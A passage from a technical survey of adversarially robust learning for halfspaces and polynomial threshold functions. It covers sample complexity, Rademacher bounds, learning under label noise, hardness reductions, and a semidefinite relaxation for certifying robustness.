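Constant classifiers fit the same description with w = 0 and b = ±2δ. The vector v of these n + 2 values is a linear function of the n + 1 numbers w₁, …, wₙ and b, so every v lies in a single subspace of dimension at most n + 1. Some nonzero vector u is therefore perpendicular to every v. We can assume that the entries of u sum to at least zero, replacing u by −u if necessary.

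Suppose some halfspace is robustly correct wherever uᵢ > 0 and makes a robust mistake everywhere else. Then every product uᵢ(vᵢ − δ) is nonnegative, and those with uᵢ > 0 are positive, so the sum of all the products is positive. But u·v = 0, so the same sum equals −δ(u₁ + … + uₙ₊₂), which is at most zero. No halfspace can produce this pattern, so no set of n + 2 examples allows every pattern.

For three positive examples at −1, 0 and 1 on the line, u = (1, −2, 1), and no halfspace can be robustly correct at −1 and 1 but mistaken at 0. The proof scales ‖w‖₁ to 1, which gives every example the same threshold δ because all the examples share the same perturbation set.

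The usual sample bounds apply with n + 1 in place of the VC dimension. In the realizable setting, RERM needs order (n log(1/ε) + log(1/η))/ε examples. In the agnostic setting, Montasser and colleagues state a bound of order (n + log(1/η))/ε², and Cullina and colleagues prove one with an extra logarithmic factor. Diakonikolas and colleagues say that agnostic robust learning needs essentially as many examples as ordinary agnostic learning. These bounds hold for a proper learner, so RERM does not fail for halfspaces as it does for some other classes.

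### Why δ does not appear

In the realizable setting, the worst case over all distributions requires the same number of examples at every positive radius δ, even though fewer distributions satisfy the assumption when δ is larger. If some halfspace is robust at radius δ on a distribution, multiplying all the data by 10 gives a new distribution on which a halfspace is robust at radius 10δ, and the learning problem is otherwise the same.

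Robust learning is also as hard as ordinary learning. Take the origin and the n points at distance R along the coordinate axes. Halfspaces can label these n + 1 points in every possible way. The labelling with the smallest margin separates the origin from all the other points, and its best hyperplane is x₁ + … + xₙ = R/2, at ℓ∞ distance R/(2n) from each point. If R > 2nδ, each labelling has a halfspace that achieves it robustly. For n = 100 and δ = 0.1, R = 21 is enough.

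A distribution can now put most of its mass on the origin and spread a remainder of order ε evenly over the other n points, with labels chosen by coin flips. The labels in the sample give no information about the other labels, so a learner has to see most of the n points, which takes order n/ε examples. The same construction works for a larger δ if R is also larger.

The argument fails if the points cannot be moved apart. Gourdeau studies strings of n bits under an adversary who may flip up to n − 1 of them, using the true-function notion of robust error. The adversary can turn an input into any string except its exact opposite. A classifier that disagrees with the true function on two or more strings therefore fails at every input, and one that disagrees on a single string fails everywhere except at that string's opposite. No classifier can fail on exactly one of three inputs, so the VC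 dimension of the robust loss is at most 2 for every class, and it is exactly 2 for halfspaces for any n.

### Ordinary learning with a large margin

A margin can therefore reduce the number of examples needed only if the diameter of the data is also bounded. In ordinary learning, the two together can make this number independent of the dimension. Let the aspect ratio ρ be the Euclidean diameter of the data divided by the largest Euclidean margin that a halfspace achieves on them. By a classical theorem of Vapnik, an SVM trained on m examples has expected error of order at most ρ²/m.

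Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, give a sharp guarantee that holds for all large-margin halfspaces at once. Suppose the data lie in a ball of radius 1, and a halfspace through the origin has margin at least γ on every training example, where γ ≥ 1/√m. With probability 1 − η, its error is at most a constant times

log(eγ²m)/(γ²m) + log(e/η)/m.

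Earlier bounds had log m or log² m where the new bound has log(eγ²m). The new bound does not involve the dimension n, and it matches a lower bound from 2020, so only the constant can improve.

### Separated data

Robust learning does not always share this advantage. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) studies the realizable setting with a bounded aspect ratio ρ. For any δ > 0, any bound on ρ above 20, and any learner that outputs a halfspace, there is a distribution on which the learner's expected robust error is at least of order n/m for large m. An SVM trained on the same distribution has expected ordinary error at most of order ρ²/m. The result holds for every ℓp norm with p > 1, including ℓ∞.

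Under ℓ∞, the construction uses n segments of length R = 4.5δ√n. Each starts on a different axis, at distance R from the origin, and runs in the direction (1, …, 1). A hyperplane crosses each segment near its middle. The data are negative before the crossing and positive after it, with an empty gap around the crossing that takes up 4/9 of the segment. Any hyperplane that passes through all the gaps has ordinary error 0, and the aspect ratio is about 8 in every dimension.

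The ends of the gaps lie at ℓ∞ distance δ from the original hyperplane, so a robust hyperplane must cross every gap exactly in the middle. A learner sees about m/n examples on each segment, so it can locate the ends of each gap only to within about n/m of the segment's length. Its halfspace then makes robust mistakes on about an n/m fraction of the data.

Earlier lower bounds of this kind used Gaussian data with overlapping classes. For example, Schmidt and colleagues found a pair of spherical Gaussians for which accurate classification takes a constant number of examples, but robust classification takes on the order of √n. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that these gaps depend on the best robust error being larger than the best ordinary error. In their own construction both errors are zero, so the extra examples are needed only to locate the boundary more precisely.

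No halfspace is robust on the hard distributions at any radius above δ. For data on which some halfspace is robust at a larger radius, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose an adversarial version of the perceptron. It starts from w = 0 and goes through the sample once. For each example (x, y), it finds the worst corner z of the box around x and adds yz to w if y(w·z) ≤ 0. The expected robust error is at most of order ρ_δ²/m, where ρ_δ is the aspect ratio after replacing every example with its whole box.

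Under ℓ∞, this bound depends on the dimension n through the diameter, because each box has a diagonal of length 2δ√n. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the bound independent of the dimension, and n does not appear explicitly in the formula, but the description is accurate only while δ√n is small compared with the data.

### A comparison in numbers

Suppose two data sets in n = 10,000 dimensions each have Euclidean diameter 2. In the sparse data set, the halfspace sgn(x₁) has a Euclidean margin of 0.5. In the dense one, the halfspace with n equal weights has the same margin. The two are equivalent for ordinary learning, with ρ² = (2/0.5)² = 16 in both.

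The boxes increase the diameter to at most 2 + 2δ√n = 2 + 200δ. They reduce the margin to 0.5 − δ in the sparse data set and to 0.5 − 100δ in the dense one. The table gives the resulting bounds on ρ_δ². Dividing an entry by ε gives the number of examples for expected robust error ε, up to a constant factor.

| δ | Sparse data set | Dense data set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 19 | 30 |
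| 0.004 | 32 | 784 |
| 0.0049 | 36 | about 89,000 |
| 0.01 | 67 | halfspace not robust |
| 0.1 | 3,025 | halfspace not robust |

The VC bound gives n + 1 = 10,001 in every row, apart from a logarithmic factor. At δ = 0.004, robustness doubles the perceptron bound for the sparse data set and multiplies it by 49 for the dense one. As δ approaches 0.005, the slack in the dense data set disappears and its perceptron bound grows without limit, so the VC bound becomes better. The sparse data set still has plenty of slack at δ = 0.1, and its perceptron bound grows mainly because the boxes are much larger than the data.

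### Bounds on the weights

Learners that minimise a convex loss often also limit the size of the weights, and this limit can replace n in a sample bound. Proofs of such bounds usually use the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of real-valued functions can fit random noise. Each training example gets a random sign σᵢ, and the complexity is the expected value, over these signs, of the largest average of σᵢg(xᵢ, yᵢ) that any function g in the class achieves. For a bounded loss, it determines, up to constants, how far the training loss and the expected loss can differ for any function in the class.

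Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, apply it to halfspaces through the origin with ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W under an ℓ∞ attack. Let Rad be the complexity of the ordinary functions w·x, and let Rad_δ be that of the worst-case margins y(w·x) − δ‖w‖₁. For some constant c between 0 and 1,

max(Rad, cδW n^(1−1/p)/√m) ≤ Rad_δ ≤ Rad + δW n^(1−1/p)/√m.

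The extra term comes from the penalty δ‖w‖₁, which is the same for every example. Averaging over the sample multiplies this penalty by the mean of m random signs, whose typical size is 1/√m. Under the constraint ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W, the largest possible ‖w‖₁ is W n^(1−1/p), reached when all weights have equal size. The extra term therefore grows like √n under a Euclidean norm constraint (p = 2), and only an ℓ1 constraint (p = 1) removes the growth with n.

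*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) extends the result to attacks in any ℓr norm. The factor n^(1−1/p) becomes the larger of n^(1−1/r−1/p) and 1, and the extra term is this factor times a value between δW/(2√(2m)) and δW/(2√m).

| Attack | ‖w‖₁ ≤ W | ‖w‖₂ ≤ W | ‖w‖∞ ≤ W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1 | √n | n |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 1 | √n |
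| ℓ1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The extra term does not depend on the dimension if the learner bounds the weights in the norm dual to the attack's, or in any ℓp norm with a smaller p. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri recommend choosing the regulariser accordingly. With an ℓ1 constraint, however, their upper bound on the ordinary complexity Rad still depends on the dimension through a factor √(2 log(2n)).

Yin and colleagues wanted to explain why robust training often generalises poorly. They cite a deep network trained on CIFAR-10 images that reached about 96% robust accuracy on its training data but only 47% on test data. In their view, the VC result for halfspaces does not explain such gaps, because the VC dimension is the same with and without an adversary. The two results are compatible because the VC bound covers all distributions, including those on which ordinary learning already needs order n/ε examples,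 while norm bounds show how many fewer examples ordinary learning can need on favourable data. In experiments with linear classifiers and neural networks, Yin and colleagues found that the gap between robust training and test error grew with the dimension of the data and that ℓ1 regularisation could reduce it.

Their lower bound shows that some classifier in the class may have very different robust losses on the sample and on fresh data, but the learner need not choose that classifier. It is therefore weaker evidence than the lower bound of Bhattacharjee and colleagues for separated data, which applies to whichever halfspace the learner outputs.

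The linear program for robust fitting already minimises ‖w‖₁. Suppose some halfspace through the origin is robust at a radius r > δ on all the data, and run the program without the offset b. Its solution then has ‖w‖₁ at most 1/(r − δ). If every coordinate of the data is between −1 and 1, the upper bound of Awasthi, Frank and Mohri limits the robust error to

2(√(2 log(2n)) + δ/2) / ((r − δ)√m),

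plus a term of order √(log(1/η)/m). For r = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the main term falls to 0.1 at about 51,000 examples. In a million dimensions, it does so at about 74,000. The sparse data set above has r = 0.5, so it benefits from this bound if its coordinates lie in that range. For the equal-weights halfspace of the dense data set, r is only 0.005, and the same calculation asks for more than 300 million examples even when δ is tiny.

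## Fitting a robust halfspace when labels are noisy

A single wrong label can leave the linear program for robust fitting without a solution, however well a halfspace fits the other examples. Suppose the sample contains the same point x twice, once with label +1 and once with label −1. The two constraints are w·x + b − δU ≥ 1 and −(w·x + b) − δU ≥ 1, where U = u₁ + … + uₙ. Adding them gives −2δU ≥ 2, which is impossible because U cannot be negative.

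A learner that knew which labels were wrong could delete those examples and solve the program for the rest. But if 10 labels out of 1,000 are wrong, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of 10 to try. A general shortcut is unlikely to exist, even without an adversary. Montasser and colleagues note that when labels can be wrong in arbitrary ways, even weak learning of halfspaces, which only requires doing slightly better than a coin flip, is intractable.

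A margin makes the problem easier. In this section the halfspaces pass through the origin, and the data are scaled so that every example has norm at most 1 in the adversary's norm. The radius δ then equals the normalised margin γ. For images with pixel values scaled to [−1, 1], an ℓ∞ radius of γ = 0.1 lets the adversary change every pixel by up to about 13 grey levels out of 255.

### Random label noise

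In the mildest model of noise, some halfspace w\* is robust at radius γ on all the data, and each label is then flipped independently with the same probability β < 1/2. No classifier can have robust error below β, because the flips don't depend on x. The learner therefore aims for robust error at most β + ε.

The hinge loss works poorly when labels are noisy. An example (x, y) has margin s = y(w·x), where w is scaled to have dual norm at most 1, and its hinge loss is max(1 − s/γ, 0). If w classifies a point correctly with a large margin, flipping the label makes the margin very negative and the loss large. With enough flipped labels, the hinge loss therefore penalises correct predictions with large margins.

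Montasser and colleagues repair this by changing the slopes. Their loss is

φ(s) = (1 − λ)(1 − s/γ) for s ≤ γ,

φ(s) = λ(1 − s/γ) for s > γ,

where λ is between 0 and 1/2. At λ = 0 this is the hinge loss. For λ > 0 the loss keeps falling beyond the margin, so a confident correct answer earns a credit. As the margin of a correctly classified point grows beyond γ, the flipped labels raise the average loss at a rate proportional to β(1 − λ), and the unflipped ones lower it at a rate proportional to λ(1 − β). The two effects cancel when λ = β.

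The table gives the loss averaged over the label noise for β = 0.1 and γ = 0.1. The first column is the margin with respect to the true label.

| Margin before noise | Hinge loss (λ = 0) | Adjusted loss (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| −0.1 | 1.80 | 1.62 |

The hinge loss is higher for a point at the largest possible margin than for a point on the boundary. The adjusted loss is 0.18 for every point with margin at least γ and higher for every other point.

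A low average loss now implies a low robust error. A point with margin 0.05 or less has a loss at least 0.36 above the minimum. If the learned halfspace has average loss within 0.018 of the minimum, at most 0.018/0.36 = 5% of points have such a small margin. Even if all of these count as robust mistakes at radius 0.05, the robust error is at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14.5%, compared with the unavoidable 10%. This argument works only for a radius smaller than γ, because the loss at a margin just below γ is barely higher than the loss at γ.

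The loss is convex, so the learner can minimise it by stochastic mirror descent, a form of gradient descent adapted to the norm that constrains w. For attacks in any ℓp norm with p between 1 and ∞, this takes time polynomial in n, 1/ε, 1/γ and 1/(1 − 2β). The factor 1/(1 − 2β) grows without bound as β approaches 1/2, where the labels carry no information.

The main proof gives robustness at radius γ/2, and Montasser and colleagues remark that the same method reaches (1 − c)γ for any constant c > 0. In polynomial threshold function terms, the approximation factor κ can be any constant above 1. The proof does not establish robustness at the full radius γ, although the wording of their summary theorem implies it.

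The proof sets λ slightly above the noise rate β, to (β + εγ/2)/(1 + εγ), which is about 0.102 for β = 0.1, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05. The learner therefore needs an accurate value for β. Without one, it can run the method over a fine grid of λ values and keep the halfspace with the fewest robust mistakes on fresh examples.

Montasser and colleagues left open the case of Massart noise, where the probability that a label is flipped may vary from point to point but never exceeds β. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin: Massart is No Harder than Random* (2025) studies halfspaces with a margin under this noise, but its guarantee is for ordinary error, so it does not by itself settle the robust question.

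### A benchmark for arbitrary noise

In the agnostic setting, nothing is assumed about how the labels go wrong. Let OPT(γ) be the lowest robust error at radius γ that any halfspace achieves. The learner must output a halfspace whose robust error at the smaller radius γ/κ is at most

α · OPT(γ) + ε,

where α ≥ 1 is the factor allowed on the error. If OPT(γ) is 10% and ε is 1%, the limit is 11.1% for α = 1.01 and 16% for α = 1.5.

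Measuring the learner's error at a smaller radius also makes the target easier to meet. In the earlier ungapped example, with x uniform on [−1, 1] and y = sgn(x), OPT(0.2) is 20%. With κ = 2, the learner's error is compared with this 20% but measured at radius 0.1, where sgn(x) fails on only 10% of points.

Both concessions are necessary for the running times below. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that with κ = 1, no proper learner for ℓ∞ attacks at γ = 0.5 runs in time polynomial in n and 1/ε for any constant α, unless NP is contained in RP. Their proof starts from examples for which it is hard to find a good halfspace even when no margin is required. It adds to each example a coordinate equal to its label, then adds many copies of the positive example (1, …, 1, 0). With ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1, a halfspace can reach margin 0.5 on the copies only if it puts at most half its weight on the new coordinate.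 That coordinate then adds at most 0.5 to the margin of any other example. The example therefore reaches margin 0.5 only if the old coordinates also classify it correctly, so the learner has to solve the original hard problem.

This construction depends on the exact radius. Shrinking the old coordinates of the hard examples does not change the original problem, because without a margin only signs matter. After enough shrinking, a halfspace that puts half its weight on the new coordinate and spreads the rest evenly has margin at least 0.499 on every example, so the problem is trivial at radius 0.499.

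The need for α > 1 comes from a different argument, a reduction from the problem of finding a clique in *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2019). A clique is a set of k vertices in a graph that are all joined to one another. Each vertex gets a coordinate, and a clique corresponds to a halfspace with weight 1/√k on its k vertices and zero elsewhere. For every pair of vertices without an edge, an example is used to check that at most one of the two has a positive weight. The margin is of order 1/√k. A proper learner with α = 1 and running time f(1/γ) · poly(n, 1/ε), for any function f, would therefore find cliques faster than complexity theorists believe possible.

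Polynomial time is enough if a large α is acceptable. The hinge loss max(1 − s/γ, 0) of any example is at most 1 + 1/γ, so the best halfspace has average loss at most (1 + 1/γ) · OPT(γ). An example with margin γ/2 or less has loss at least 1/2. Minimising the hinge loss therefore gives robust error at most 2(1 + 1/γ) · OPT(γ) at radius γ/2, plus a sampling error. For γ = 0.1 the factor is 22. If 0.1% of the labels are bad, this gives a useful bound of 2.2%, but if 5% are bad, the bound is 110% and guarantees nothing.

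### Euclidean attacks

For ℓ2 attacks, the 2019 algorithm reaches α = 1.01 with order 1/(ε²γ²) examples, the smallest possible order, in time

poly(n/ε) · 2^Õ(1/γ²),

where Õ hides logarithmic factors. The main theorem bounds the ordinary error of the learned halfspace, but a remark extends the bound to its robust error at radius 0.99γ. The exponent does not contain n, so the dimension adds only a polynomial factor.

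The algorithm approximates the best halfspace w\* in stages. Let a = α − 1, and suppose that the current guess w makes more than α · OPT(γ) mistakes at radius γ/2. Then w\* classifies at least a fraction a/2 of the examples on which w fails with margin γ. On each of these, the margins of w\* and w differ by at least γ/2. The failing examples are therefore spread out in the direction w\* − w, and the algorithm can compute their main directions of variation, which capture part of w\* − w.

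The algorithm takes the top k of these directions, lays a fine grid over the space they span, and tries each grid point as a correction to w. For some k and some grid point, the squared distance to w\* falls by at least roughly kaγ²/8. The squared distance starts at 1, so the values of k over all stages add up to at most about 8/(aγ²). Trying every sequence of corrections produces 2^Õ(1/(aγ²)) candidates, and the algorithm keeps the one with the fewest margin mistakes on the sample.

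An earlier proper learner by Ben-David and Simon achieved α = 1 in time poly(n) · (1/ε)^Õ(1/γ²). For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, ignoring hidden factors, the second term is 100¹⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰. Allowing a factor of 1.01 on the error reduces it to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

A much faster proper learner is unlikely. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) states that no algorithm solves 3SAT, the problem of satisfying a Boolean formula made of three-literal clauses, in time subexponential in the number of variables. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved in 2019 that, under the randomised version of ETH, a proper learner needs time 2^((1/γ)^(2−o(1))) for every constant α, where o(1) is a term that vanishes as γ shrinks. An exponent of (1/γ)^1.99 would therefore contradict the hypothesis. The bound comes from the noise and the requirement of proper output, and it holds even if the learner is judged only on ordinary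 error, with no robustness required.

Accepting an approximation factor α larger than 1.01 allows faster learning. A second algorithm in the 2019 paper runs in time poly(n) · (1/ε)^Õ(1/(αγ)²). At γ = 0.1, 1/(αγ)² falls from 25 for α = 2 to 4 for α = 5 and 1 for α = 10. The perceptron reaches α = 1/γ in polynomial time. Unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time proper learner can achieve α = (1/γ)^(1/polylog log(1/γ)), but one with α = √(1/γ) remains possible.

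### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

The 2020 paper by the same three researchers gives a simpler algorithm that covers every ℓp norm with p ≥ 2. Let ν = 1 − 1/κ be the fraction of the radius that the learner gives up, so that it is judged at radius (1 − ν)γ. With a = α − 1 as before, the guarantees are:

| Attack | Number of examples | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| ℓp, 2 ≤ p < ∞ | order p/(ε²ν²γ²) | (1/a)^O(p/(ν²γ²)) · poly(n/ε) |
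| ℓ∞ | order log n/(ε²ν²γ²) | n^O(log(1/a)/(ν²γ²)) · poly(1/ε) |

For a = ν = 0.1 and fixed p, the running time is 2^O(1/γ²) · poly(n/ε) for ℓp and n^O(1/γ²) · poly(1/ε) for ℓ∞. In the ℓ∞ bound, the dimension n is the base of the exponential rather than part of a polynomial factor.

The algorithm uses an online learner, which sees examples one at a time and updates its halfspace after each mistake, as the perceptron does. A mistake is an example on which the learner's halfspace has margin below (1 − ν)γ. If some halfspace has margin γ on all the examples, the learner makes at most M mistakes. This bound no longer holds when labels are noisy, so the algorithm tries to give the learner only good examples, meaning those that w\* classifies with margin γ.

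The algorithm starts each run with an empty list. In each round, the online learner turns the list into a halfspace, and the algorithm finds the examples in the sample on which that halfspace fails. It then either stops, with probability 1/2, or adds a random failing example to the list. If the halfspace still makes more than α · OPT(γ) mistakes, the failures outnumber the bad examples by a factor of at least α, so the randomly chosen example is good with probability at least a/2. A run that picks only good examples and does not stop too early must succeed, because the online learner cannot make more than M mistakes on them. Such a run occurs with probability at least (a/4)^(M+1), so the algorithm does about (4/a)^(M+1) runs and keeps the best halfspace.

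The running time is exponential in the mistake bound M, which depends on the norm. For finite p, M is of order (p − 1)/(ν²γ²), while for ℓ∞ it is of order log n/(ν²γ²). Since 2^(log₂ n/γ²) = n^(1/γ²), the logarithm in M becomes a power of n in the running time.

To see where the logarithm comes from, suppose the right halfspace is sgn(xⱼ) for one unknown coordinate j. In the ℓ∞ ball, every coordinate of x can be +1 or −1, so an opponent can choose x so that half the remaining candidates output +1 and half output −1. Whatever the learner predicts, the opponent can declare the other answer correct and still keep half the candidates. The learner makes log₂ n mistakes, about 13 for n = 10,000, even though the right halfspace always has margin 1. In the ℓ2 ball, at most 1/γ² coordinates of x can have size γ or more, so no single example can test most of the candidates.

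The change from finite p to ℓ∞ is gradual. For p = ln n, the ℓp norm of a vector is at most e ≈ 2.7 times its ℓ∞ norm. In 10,000 dimensions, ln n is about 9, so an ℓp bound with p near 9 behaves like the ℓ∞ bound. Finite p is easier than ℓ∞ only when p stays fixed as n grows.

### The exponents in numbers

Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the exponents, the terms that depend on γ are:

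| γ | 1/γ² | ℓ2: 2^(1/γ²) | ℓ∞, n = 100: n^(1/γ²) | ℓ∞, n = 10,000: n^(1/γ²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11.1 | about 2,200 | about 10²² | about 10⁴⁴ |
| 0.1 | 100 | about 10³⁰ | 10²⁰⁰ | 10⁴⁰⁰ |

The ignored constants are large. With the perceptron as the online learner and ordinary error as the target, M is at most 11 for γ = 0.3 and 100 for γ = 0.1. For a = 0.1, the number of runs required by the analysis is then about 40¹² ≈ 10¹⁹ for γ = 0.3 and 40¹⁰¹ ≈ 10¹⁶² for γ = 0.1. These worst-case bounds do not describe the running time on a typical data set, but they show that the theorems classify the problem's difficulty rather than provide practical methods.

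The columns compare equal values of γ. Data in the unit ℓ∞ ball have Euclidean length at most √n, and a box of radius γ lies within a Euclidean ball of radius γ√n. Dividing by √n reduces these bounds to 1 and γ, so the ℓ2 learner can run at the same γ and produce a halfspace that resists the ℓ∞ attack, up to the usual loss in radius.

The benchmark changes to the best error against all Euclidean perturbations of size γ√n. A halfspace with equal weights has the same error as before, because its worst perturbation is the same in both cases. But the error can be much higher for a halfspace that uses only one coordinate. For n = 10,000 and γ = 0.1, the Euclidean radius is 10, while the coordinate itself is never larger than 1. The extra difficulty of ℓ∞ thus comes from competing with sparse halfspaces, which ℓ∞ robustness favours.

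### Is ℓ∞ really harder?

Proper learning is harder for ℓ∞ than for ℓ2 under Gap-ETH, a stronger version of ETH. Gap-ETH states that no subexponential algorithm can distinguish satisfiable 3SAT formulas from those in which every assignment violates some fixed fraction of the clauses. Under its randomised version, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved in 2020 that for some constant ν > 0, no proper learner for ℓ∞ with α = 1.5 runs in time f(1/γ) · n^o(1/γ²) · poly(1/ε), for any function f. The ℓ2 algorithm runs in time f(1/γ) · poly(n/ε) for some function f, which no such ℓ∞ learner can match.

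The proof encodes the problem of choosing a label for each of k vertices so that the choices agree. Under Gap-ETH, no algorithm solves this problem much faster than trying all n^O(k) combinations. The intended halfspace spreads its weight over k coordinates, about 1/k on each. Earlier reductions tested a few coordinates at a time, which limits the margin to order 1/k. The new reduction adds all k weights with random signs, which typically gives a sum of size 1/√k. If the choices agree, the examples merge the weights into fewer, larger ones, which increases the sum by a constant factor. The margin γ is now of order 1/√k, so k is of order 1/γ², and n^O(k) becomes n^O(1/γ²).

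This lower bound has gaps that the ℓ2 bound does not. Even the intended halfspace fails at least half of the random-sign tests, so the method cannot rule out factors α of 2 or more. The bound also applies only when ν is small. A faster ℓ∞ learner might exist if it gives up 90% of the radius or aims only for low ordinary error.

### Proper and improper learners

All the lower bounds above that depend on γ, and the one for κ = 1, apply only to proper learners. For Euclidean margins, faster improper learners are known. One reaches α = 1 in time poly(n/ε) · 2^Õ(1/γ), and a later version runs in time poly(n/ε) · 2^Õ(1/(αγ)) for any α ≥ 1. However, the number of examples they need is also exponential in 1/γ, up to logarithmic factors, while the proper learner needs only order 1/(ε²γ²).

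These improper learners have guarantees only for ordinary error, and their predicted label may change when an example is slightly perturbed. The guarantees therefore do not imply that improper learning makes robust fitting faster, a question Diakonikolas and colleagues left open in 2020.

Work from 2026 has made progress on related problems but has not changed these exponents. *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (2026) gives algorithms that learn intersections of several halfspaces in time close to known lower bounds. For Gaussian data, *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) gives proper learners of a single halfspace that run nearly as fast as the best improper ones, and *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (2026) cites a cryptographic lower bound that also applies to improper learners.

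## Checking whether a polynomial classifier keeps its label

The guarantees for halfspaces all depend on the margin condition y(w·x + b) > δ‖w‖₁, which is easy to check at any point. For PTFs of degree 2 or more, checking whether the classifier keeps its label around a point is NP-hard. At degree 2, a semidefinite program can solve an approximate version of this problem, with a loss of a factor κ of order √log n in the radius.

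### Why the halfspace margin does not carry over

A PTF is a halfspace over the monomials of x, but its margin there, the value of the polynomial divided by a norm of its coefficients, does not determine how far x is from the decision boundary. For example, let p(x) = x₁x₂, whose only nonzero coefficient is 1. The value of p is 1 at (1, 1), (0.1, 10) and (0.01, 100), so the margin is 1 at all three points. The boundary of sgn(p) consists of the two coordinate axes, and the smallest change that lets an adversary reach it is 1 from the first point, 0.1 from the second and 0.01 from the third.

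For a halfspace, a perturbation z changes the value of w·x by w·z at every point x. For the polynomial x₁x₂, the change is x₂z₁ + x₁z₂ + z₁z₂, which depends on x. At (0.1, 10), for example, changing only the first coordinate by z₁ changes the value by 10z₁.

One could instead bound each monomial separately over the box and combine the bounds. This is safe but can be far too pessimistic. Consider p(x) = x² − x + 0.5 on the real line, at x = 1 with δ = 0.5. Over the box, x² is at least 0.25 and x is at most 1.5, so the lower bound on p is 0.25 − 1.5 + 0.5 = −0.75, which does not rule out a change of label. The bound is loose because x² cannot be 0.25 when x is 1.5. In fact, p(x) is at least 0.25 for every real x, so the classifier is robust at every radius.

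### Maximising a polynomial over a cube

To check a labelled point (x, y), let g(z) = −y·p(x + z). An adversary who adds z to x succeeds when g(z) is positive. Apart from ties at zero, the classifier is δ-robust at (x, y) exactly when the maximum of g over the cube −δ ≤ zᵢ ≤ δ is negative. Shifting a polynomial does not change its degree, so g has the same degree as p. At degree 1, the maximum is −y(w·x + b) + δ‖w‖₁, which is negative exactly when the margin condition y(w·x + b) > δ‖w‖₁ holds.

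At degree 2 the problem already includes maximum cut, as Gribling, de Klerk and Vera (2025), in *Revisiting the convergence rate of the Lasserre hierarchy for polynomial optimization*, point out. Maximum cut asks how to split the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. To turn it into a robustness check, take one coordinate per vertex and the classifier

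sgn(K − ½ − ¼ Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²),

where the sum runs over the edges of the graph and K is a positive whole number. The label at the origin is +1. At a corner of the cube with δ = 1, each vertex has the value +1 or −1, and a quarter of the sum counts the edges whose ends differ. The sum is convex, so it is largest at a corner. The classifier is therefore robust at the origin with δ = 1 exactly when no split cuts K or more edges, and deciding that is NP-hard. Trying every corner is hopeless even for small images: with 784 pixels the cube has about 10²³⁶ corners.

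### A wrong label nearby, or a certificate

Awasthi and colleagues therefore relax the task. Given a classifier, a point and a radius δ, the algorithm must either find a wrongly labelled point within κδ of the given point or certify that none exists within δ. Either answer is acceptable when the nearest wrongly labelled point is between δ and κδ away.

To do this, it is enough to find a ẑ with ‖ẑ‖∞ ≤ κδ whose value g(ẑ) is at least the maximum of g over the original cube. If g(ẑ) is positive, x + ẑ is a wrongly labelled point within κδ of x. If g(ẑ) is negative, so is the maximum over the original cube, and no wrongly labelled point exists within δ of x.

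Standard approximation algorithms instead stay inside the cube and accept a smaller value, which is of little use when only the sign matters. Suppose g(z) = h(z) − 1 and the maximum of h over the cube is 1.2, so an adversarial point exists. An algorithm that reaches half the maximum of h finds a point with g = 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, which is not adversarial. If h has only quadratic terms, scaling that point by √2 doubles h and gives g = 0.2, so the scaled point gets the wrong label, but at a somewhat larger radius.

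A conference reviewer objected that Awasthi and colleagues used the constant-label notion for adversarial examples but the given-label notion for robust error. In the final version, they state that the guarantee holds for both definitions. The only difference is whether the sign in front of p comes from the classifier's output at x or from y.

### The semidefinite program

At degree 2, g has the form

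g(z) = Σ Aᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + Σ bᵢzᵢ + c.

The relaxation replaces each number zᵢ with a vector uᵢ and the number 1 with a unit vector u₀. Products become inner products:

maximise Σ Aᵢⱼ(uᵢ·uⱼ) + Σ bᵢ(uᵢ·u₀) + c

subject to ‖uᵢ‖² ≤ δ² for every i, and ‖u₀‖² = 1.

Any z in the cube gives a solution uᵢ = zᵢu₀ with value g(z), in which all the vectors lie on one line. The program's maximum is therefore at least the maximum of g. If the program's maximum is negative, this certifies that the classifier is robust at the point. If it is positive, the classifier may still be robust, because letting the vectors point in different directions can raise the program's maximum above that of g.

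The new problem is easier because its objective and constraints are linear in the inner products, and the possible tables of inner products form a convex set. A matrix X is such a table exactly when it is positive semidefinite, meaning that it is symmetric and vᵀXv ≥ 0 for every vector v. Maximising a linear function over these matrices under linear constraints is called semidefinite programming (SDP), and it takes polynomial time to reach any desired accuracy. For n = 784, the matrix has 785 rows and 308,505 distinct entries.

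### Rounding the vectors back to numbers

If the program's maximum is positive, the algorithm has to turn the vectors into a perturbation. It splits each uᵢ into a part along u₀, of length aᵢ = uᵢ·u₀, and a part vᵢ perpendicular to u₀. It then draws a vector ζ of independent standard Gaussian numbers and sets

ẑᵢ = aᵢ + vᵢ·ζ.

The random part has mean zero, so the average of ẑᵢ is aᵢ = uᵢ·u₀. In the product ẑᵢẑⱼ, the cross terms average to zero and (vᵢ·ζ)(vⱼ·ζ) averages to vᵢ·vⱼ. The average of ẑᵢẑⱼ is therefore aᵢaⱼ + vᵢ·vⱼ = uᵢ·uⱼ, including when i = j. Each term of g has an average equal to its value in the program, so the average of g(ẑ) equals the program's maximum.

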